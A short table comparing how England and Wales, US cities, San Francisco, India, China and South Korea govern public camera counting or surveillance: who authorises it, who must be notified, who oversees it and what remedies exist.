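| Place | Who must authorise the count? | Who must be told? | Who checks? | What remedy exists if nobody was identified? |
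|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No outside body | The public, usually through signs | ICO; the camera commissioner can only advise | Complaint to the ICO, or judicial review of the decision |
| United States, most cities | Nobody outside the police or city | Usually nobody | Courts, if someone has standing to sue | Almost none |
| San Francisco | The Board of Supervisors, but police can start up to a year earlier | The board and the public, through a published policy | The board | A lawsuit to enforce the ordinance |
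| India | No outside body under the data protection act | Often nobody, if an exemption applies | Data Protection Board, from 2027 for most duties | A constitutional petition |
| China | No independent body; the operator registers with police | Police, and the public through signs | Mainly the police | A complaint to the authorities |
| South Korea | No outside body, but public bodies must consult first | Residents, and the public through signs | Personal Information Protection Commission | A complaint, or a court order sought by a qualified organisation |
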